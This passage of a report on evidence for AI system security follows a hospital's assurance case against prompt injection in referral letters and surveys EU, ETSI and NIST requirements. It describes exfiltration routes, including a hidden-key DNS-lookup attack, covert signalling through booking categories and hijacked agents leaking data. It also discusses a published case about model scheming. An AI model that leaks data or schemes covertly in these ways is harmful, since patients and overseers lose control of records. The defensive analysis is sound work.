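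The word "text" does not cover what the date in a confirmation can reveal. A confirmation contains only a date, a time and a clinic, but the date depends on the urgency category, which depends partly on the patient's record. Someone who sees the date may therefore infer a little about the patient's health. The hospital accepts this in writing as a known doubt.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
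|---|---|---|
| A. The model's answer can become only one of three categories | Review of the interpreter's code, and tests that feed it other answers | A later change that adds free text, such as a reason for the ranking |
| B. No confirmation contains text from a record | The message template, the data labels and tests with hostile letters | A new template that quotes the record |
| C. A letter can't take control of the software that reads it | Versions and fixes of the text extractor and inference server, and tests with malformed files | An undiscovered flaw in either program |
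| D. The machines that read letters can't contact the outside world | Firewall rules, and connection attempts from each machine | A forgotten support link or cloud backup |
| E. The running system is the approved release | File hashes, attestation reports and the release record | A change outside release control |
| F. Staff don't send a record because a letter asks for it | Written rules, and test letters to clerks | One clerk who replies |

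A side claim is that these subclaims cover every route by which record data can get out. The evidence for it is a map of where the data goes. A second engineer draws the map independently and compares the two versions.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having another team build a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. This is easier than building the case itself because one strong defeater is enough, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerability. The hospital's second team starts with F by sending clerks 60 letters that ask, in a doctor's name, for a patient's latest results. No clerk complies, but 60 trials support only a compliance rate below about 5 per cent, which is far from "no letter". The hospital therefore removes the clerks' ability to send records and routes requests to the records office, which phones the practice on a number it already holds. The records office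 could still make a mistake, so the board narrows the top claim to leaks through the referral system and asks for a separate case for the office.

C is now the weakest step. The evidence for it mainly shows that the programs have no known flaws, and Triton and SGLang had serious flaws before anyone published them. More tests would help only a little. It would be better to change the design so that the top claim doesn't depend on C. The hospital moves the booking tool to a separate machine, where a small program accepts only a referral number and one of the three categories, chooses the slot, and writes the confirmation itself. An intruder who takes over the inference server can then read the records that pass through it, but can't email them.

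He could still use the categories as a code. At about 1.6 bits per booking, sending 1,000 characters of a record would take about 5,000 bookings, and he would also need to see the resulting appointment dates. The order and timing of the bookings could carry somewhat more information. The hospital adds this to its list of accepted doubts and sets an alarm for unusual booking patterns.

The argument now depends most on D, because many people change firewall rules for reasons unrelated to referrals. The Claude Code attack, which hid a secret key in the lookup of a computer's name, shows how easily engineers overlook a route out. D is easy to check, because a program on each machine can try every night to open an outside connection and look up an outside name, and raise an alarm if either works.

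D would be false if the hospital rented its model from an outside provider, since the letters and record lines would have to leave the building. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a related threat on shared computing clusters, in which a hijacked agent with valid credentials leaks data through its encrypted connection to a model provider. Such traffic is difficult to interpret with leak-detection tools.

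This case does not use the supplier's robustness score of 98 per cent, because its claim would hold even if the model followed the instructions in every hostile letter. A robustness score could only support a much weaker claim. A case that no urgent letter waits too long would need both the score and evidence about the clinicians.

The hospital may want a single figure for its confidence. If the subclaims are independent and the steps deductive, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each subclaim. If the subclaims may fail together, it is safer to add up the doubts about each and subtract the total from 100 per cent. Without C and F, the top claim rests on four subclaims and the side claim. At 99 per cent each, either method gives about 95 per cent. But these percentages are opinions, and no one has a reliable way to check them.

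Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, ran into the same problem when they applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a published argument about cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent confident in a claim that depended on seven components, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each one. They doubt anyone could reach this for judgements about future events. They suggest looking for arguments in which several lines of support back the same claim, though this helps only if the lines don't share a weakness.

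### Published cases and their critics

Developers of the most capable models have begun to publish safety cases, mostly about what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. Once the model has the skill, the developer can instead make a control case, arguing that safeguards prevent people from misusing it.

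In 2025, Google DeepMind also published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and awareness of its own situation, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one.

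Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case, using Assurance 2.0. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, but finds serious gaps. The case doesn't define "severe harm". It leaves unclear whether "the model" includes its tools, memory and safeguards, and whether "internal deployment" means a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also has no sub-argument about what would make it invalid, even though the developer is improving some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack.

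The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to the premise about stealth, which holds that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved any deception. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike losses came to an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. One good counter-example is enough to refute the premise. This argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety is therefore flawed, though that doesn't show the model is dangerous.

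Two of the reviewers also tried weighing the evidence formally, as Assurance 2.0 recommends. They found that this made them look at the evidence from new angles, but that the resulting figures were not directly useful. Barrett and colleagues thought much the same of their own figures.

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. In aviation, engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. In the cyberattack argument that Barrett studied, for example, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Feakins and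 colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a case merely confirms a decision already made.

This criticism is right about the platform. Permissions, separate machines and signed releases are design decisions, and engineers can explain why each prevents a particular harm. The criticism is harder to act on for the model, because nobody can yet say reliably which training decisions lead to which behaviour. Feakins and colleagues also note that engineers have traditionally written safety cases and security cases separately. The hospital can't easily separate them, because a letter that goes unseen harms the patient whether an attacker or an error caused the delay.

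Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) take a more modest approach in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. They are building an assurance case for a computer simulation of UK airspace that will train and test AI air traffic controllers. They claim only that the simulation is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, leave safety and security out of scope, and state that they have not yet assured it. For now, the case is a list of the evidence they still have to produce, but it is more informative than a confident top claim with undefined terms.

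Software can catch some of these faults early. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a system in which a language model drafts parts of a case and a separate program with fixed rules rejects any claim that is neither linked to evidence nor labelled as an assumption. The program would still accept a claim that rests on a fixed-attack test, because it checks only that a link exists, not how strong the evidence is. So far only worked examples support the design. Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025), in *AI Security Assurance*, offer a wider framework that covers security requirements, threats, tests and levels of confidence, but acknowledge that nobody has yet tried it on a real system.

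People, preferably outsiders, therefore still have to judge the weight of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine a company's own safety arguments as well as its raw test results. Four person-months per review would be too much for a hospital that updates its model twice a year. The hospital could have outsiders review the full case once, and afterwards only the subclaims that a release affects. In the case about leaks, the move to 8-bit weights changes only the release record under E. A new field that lets the model explain its rankings would defeat A, so the outsiders should review that change before it is used with any patient's letter.

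## What laws and standards require as evidence

The hospital has so far chosen its own claims, evidence and reviewers. Laws and standards remove some of those choices. Some apply to a model, others to a whole system or to the organisation that runs it, so a certificate for the hospital's management procedures doesn't show whether a hostile letter can fool its model.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

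The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and puts its most detailed security duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its purpose, such as recruitment or emergency patient triage, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metric used. The system must withstand faults, for instance by having a backup. It must also resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its defences must cover poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed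 to cause errors, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to the whole system, so a robust model isn't enough if an intruder can change a letter's urgency category after the model has assigned it. But the article doesn't specify a test, a success rate or the strength of attacker, so a supplier whose model resists 98 per cent of hostile letters can't tell from it whether that is enough. Measurement is left to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these rules and in the parallel ones for general-purpose models.

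The main evidence is the technical documentation, which must demonstrate compliance and give the authorities enough information to assess it. For most purposes on the list, the provider assesses its own system, but biometric systems may need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. If the AI is part of a regulated product, that product's assessment also covers Article 15. A notified body can then demand further tests, run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and examine the trained model as a last resort. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside assessor by following approved standards, but those standards must cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

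### The postponed dates

None of these high-risk rules apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

If the hospital is in the EU and builds the ranking system and puts it into service under its own name, it is both the provider and the user. Ranking routine referrals is probably not emergency triage, so the earlier date may not apply. The later date applies if the system counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

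A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended article doesn't say how large a change must be to count as significant. A hospital that retrains its model twice a year would have to decide each time whether it had lost the exemption. The rule also gives providers a reason not to update an old system, even when an update would make it safer.

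The amended act helps a provider get evidence from its suppliers. A company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider what information and technical access it will give. People who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they publish general-purpose models. The hospital could therefore ask for information about its base model, but the volunteers who maintain its inference server would not have to provide any. Inference servers had some of the most serious flaws described earlier, so the hospital would have to produce evidence about its server or pay someone else to do so.

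### European standards that are only partly ready

A harmonised standard turns a general legal duty into detailed requirements. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity begins only when the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, after the Commission has reviewed the published version against the act.

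A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, is writing the standards for the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* lists five foundational ones, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité counts 18 publications from the committee and 35 in development, but these totals include technical reports and work on other subjects.

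The first standard written to support the act appeared in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for quality management systems in organisations that provide AI. An assessor would check whether the hospital has a procedure for approving releases and follows it. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular release is secure.

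The cybersecurity standard addresses the hospital's technical questions more directly. CEN and CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. For each kind of attack named in Article 15, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. The chapter on testing covers resistance to poisoning, hostile inputs, leaks of confidential data and combined attacks by a red team. It also covers what the attacker is assumed to know, which changes require a new test, and the criteria for passing.

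These are the details a buyer needs to interpret a robustness score. But the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider could follow it completely and still run a version of Triton that lets an intruder take over the server. The draft also lets a provider use a different technique when one isn't reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. That flexibility makes sense while the methods are changing, but two providers who follow the standard may offer quite different evidence.

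To make up for lost time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on delayed standards if the earlier consultation had a positive outcome. They leave comments from that consultation for the next version. Providers get the standard sooner, but its first edition may contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital components, can fill some of the gap in conventional security. Its main duties apply from December 2027 and include handling vulnerabilities and keeping an inventory of software components. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This doesn't apply to medical devices, which the Cyber Resilience Act excludes.

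### Duties for the largest general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

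6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations,

about one fourteenth of the threshold. The hospital's base model would probably fall below it.

The provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate the model, carry out and document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with some extra time for older models.

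Under a more detailed voluntary code of practice, signatories set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker their protections should stop, including insiders and outside criminals. Like RAND's security levels, this makes claims about protecting model weights from theft easier to assess. The Digital Omnibus confirms that providers may rely on a code the Commission has found adequate, but that doing so does not create a presumption of conformity.

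Article 55 covers more than a robustness test would because it includes the infrastructure that holds the weights, but it doesn't cover the system a customer builds around the model. If the hospital used one of these models, the developer's adversarial tests would not cover the hospital's prompt, patient records or booking tool.

### ETSI's baseline for models and systems

ETSI, a European standards body, has published a baseline for AI security called EN 304 223. It builds on a British government code of practice and has 13 principles for five stages: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principles cover staff training, threat modelling, inventories, infrastructure, suppliers, testing, updates, monitoring and disposal.

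The baseline is wider than the draft cybersecurity standard because it includes infrastructure and suppliers. Developers should give recipients hashes of model components, limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs, and test before release. They should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. The evidence is therefore a mix of documents, technical records and test results, which an organisation can check internally or have an outsider check.

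EN 304 223 is available now, but it is voluntary. Despite the "EN" in its name, it also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards to support the act.

### How NIST adapts an existing control

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from its long-established catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. A control is a safeguard that an organisation selects, puts in place and assesses. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by selecting the relevant controls, changing their wording where necessary, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open.

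In January, NIST (2026) set out the method in an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast). NIST first matches its list of known attacks on AI to controls in the catalogue. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have and adds guidance for the AI system.

The outline extends AC-06, the control that requires least privilege, to models, services and automated pipelines. It suggests giving the training process, the inference service and the monitoring program separate identities, and restricting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

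At the hospital, the training process could read the archive of old letters and write a new model to a test area, but couldn't replace the model in use. The inference server could read the approved model file but not change it or open the archive. The monitoring program could read only the logs. An assessor could inspect the list of permissions, then try to overwrite the model using the inference server's identity. If the attempt failed, that would be much better evidence of least privilege than a policy that mentions it.

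The outline adds guidance to 11 controls and control enhancements without changing their official wording. For the vulnerability scanning control, it also specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. NIST proposed adding a longer list of controls, including penetration testing, provenance and integrity checks.

The hospital might need more protection than the outline provides. NIST bases the overlay on its controls for "moderate"-impact systems, and its impact scale limits that level to harm that doesn't include loss of life. A delayed cancer referral could shorten a patient's life, which would put the hospital's system in the high-impact category. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption of moderate impact.

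### The renaming to "Super Intelligence Systems"

On 20 October 2026, NIST changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September, which tells federal departments to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Earlier documents keep their original wording.

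The project still covers ordinary predictive models, language-model assistants, single agents, groups of agents and developers' own security. The abbreviation may cause some confusion because SP 800-53 already uses "SI" for its family of controls on system and information integrity.

NIST has published little of the guidance so far. The project page lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST had planned to publish two full drafts by the end of June 2026, but the page showed neither in October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. A supplier that claims in December 2026 to "follow the NIST overlays" can therefore only be following an incomplete outline. Use is voluntary, and NIST tells organisations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

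### Secure development and defence contracts

In 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, a secure-development profile for AI that supplements its general guidance on writing secure software. The profile identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security and recommends practices for protecting them, such as checking the integrity of training data before use and preventing unauthorised access to the weights. It provides evidence about how developers work, which is useful to a hospital buying a model when tests can't help, as with backdoors.

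A third NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and covers an organisation's whole security programme. NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. Guidance on agents is at an earlier stage. Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment* reports that NIST had asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agentic systems.

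The main federal requirement is in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. Section 1513 requires it to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. The framework must draw on NIST's publications and extend existing security rules for defence contractors. The act binds the Pentagon directly, but a supplier must produce evidence only once the requirements are in its contract.

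### Who checks the evidence

The table compares the instruments as they stand in December 2026.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who checks | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | One high-risk system | The provider, or a notified body in some cases | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A very large model and its infrastructure | The European Commission | Applies now |
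| European quality-management standard | The provider's organisation | The provider or an outside assessor | Published |
| European cybersecurity standard | AI-specific risks to one system | The provider or a notified body | Draft |
| ETSI baseline | Models, systems and working practices | The organisation or an assessor it chooses | Published, voluntary |
| NIST overlays | A system in an organisation with ordinary controls | The organisation's assessors | Outline only, voluntary |
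| NIST secure-development profile | The development process | The developer or its customer | Published, voluntary |
| US defence act | AI that the Pentagon uses or buys | The Pentagon | In force, with contractors bound by contract |

Many laws and standards leave the first check to the organisation. In a self-declaration, the provider examines its own evidence and takes responsibility for the result. This is cheap and quick enough to repeat for every release. The provider's engineers know the system best, but they also have the strongest reason to overlook a problem shortly before a launch.

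In management-system certification, an outside auditor checks whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them. The certificate covers procedures, including how a hospital replaces its model, so it stays relevant after a replacement but is weak evidence about any one model.

In a product assessment, an outside assessor examines a particular system. This can produce the most direct evidence, especially when the assessor runs its own tests as well as reviewing the provider's. But the result applies only to the version assessed.

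An independent audit can combine these approaches by examining the company's procedures, running system and arguments. An audit law such as Illinois's makes this outside review mandatory, but how much the public learns still depends on the audit's terms. An auditor who reads policies for a week will find different problems from one who can attack a copy of the system, and a company that picks and pays its auditor may prefer one who reads policies.

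The hospital could sensibly issue a self-declaration for each release, have outsiders test the whole system once a year, and seek certification only if customers or regulators want it. A developer whose model serves thousands of hospitals should have outsiders test every major version, because one mistake would affect all of them.

### Controls on paper

Critics of compliance argue that documents measure how well an organisation produces documents. Lupo and colleagues' finding that audit frameworks rely heavily on paperwork supports this criticism, as does the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues describe. A form can record "adversarial test completed" whether the test was a fixed set of old attacks or a long search by skilled people. Paperwork also takes time that engineers would otherwise spend fixing flaws.

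Defenders reply that without common requirements, outsiders have nothing to compare or check. Suppose two suppliers both report 98 per cent resistance. If a standard requires them to describe their tests in the same terms, the hospital may discover that one test allowed a single try and the other allowed 200. It can then tell which test was weaker, though the documents don't make either model safer.

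Written controls also let an assessor look for the difference between policy and practice. Suppose the hospital has 40 service accounts and four have more permissions than the policy allows. An assessor who checks ten at random will miss all four with probability

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

The sample therefore has a 70 per cent chance of including at least one, while a program that compares all 40 accounts with the policy would find them all. Without a written policy, neither the assessor nor the program could identify excessive permissions.

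The defenders are right about controls that someone can try to break, such as permissions, file hashes and firewall rules. Their argument is weaker for the model's own resistance to attack, because a well-documented test may still have missed an attack that works. A requirement is more useful when it specifies what the assessor should attempt than when a signed policy is enough to satisfy it.

The last table lists the parts of the hospital's platform alongside the main technical instruments. System-level evidence means a result from the assembled system that shows whether an attack on a given part leads to harm. "None" means that no instrument in the table specifically requires such a result for that part, although a broad penetration test could include any of the parts.

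| Part of the platform | AI Act and draft cybersecurity standard | ETSI baseline | NIST outline | System-level evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning tests | Records of data sources | Restricted access | **None** |
| Model file | Measures against model poisoning | Hashes for recipients | Integrity checks proposed | **None** |
| Conversion and serving software | Mostly left to ordinary cybersecurity rules | Infrastructure and supplier security | Impact analysis and scanning | **None** |
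| Processors and memory | Mostly left to ordinary cybersecurity rules | Infrastructure security | Process isolation proposed | **None** |
| Letters and the model's answers | Adversarial and red-team tests | Security tests before release | Penetration tests proposed | Yes, through red-team or penetration tests |
| Tools and permissions | General duty of resilience | Only the permissions needed | Least privilege | Only if the penetration test includes them |
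| Staff who review the ranking | Human oversight | Human oversight | Limits on staff access | **None** |
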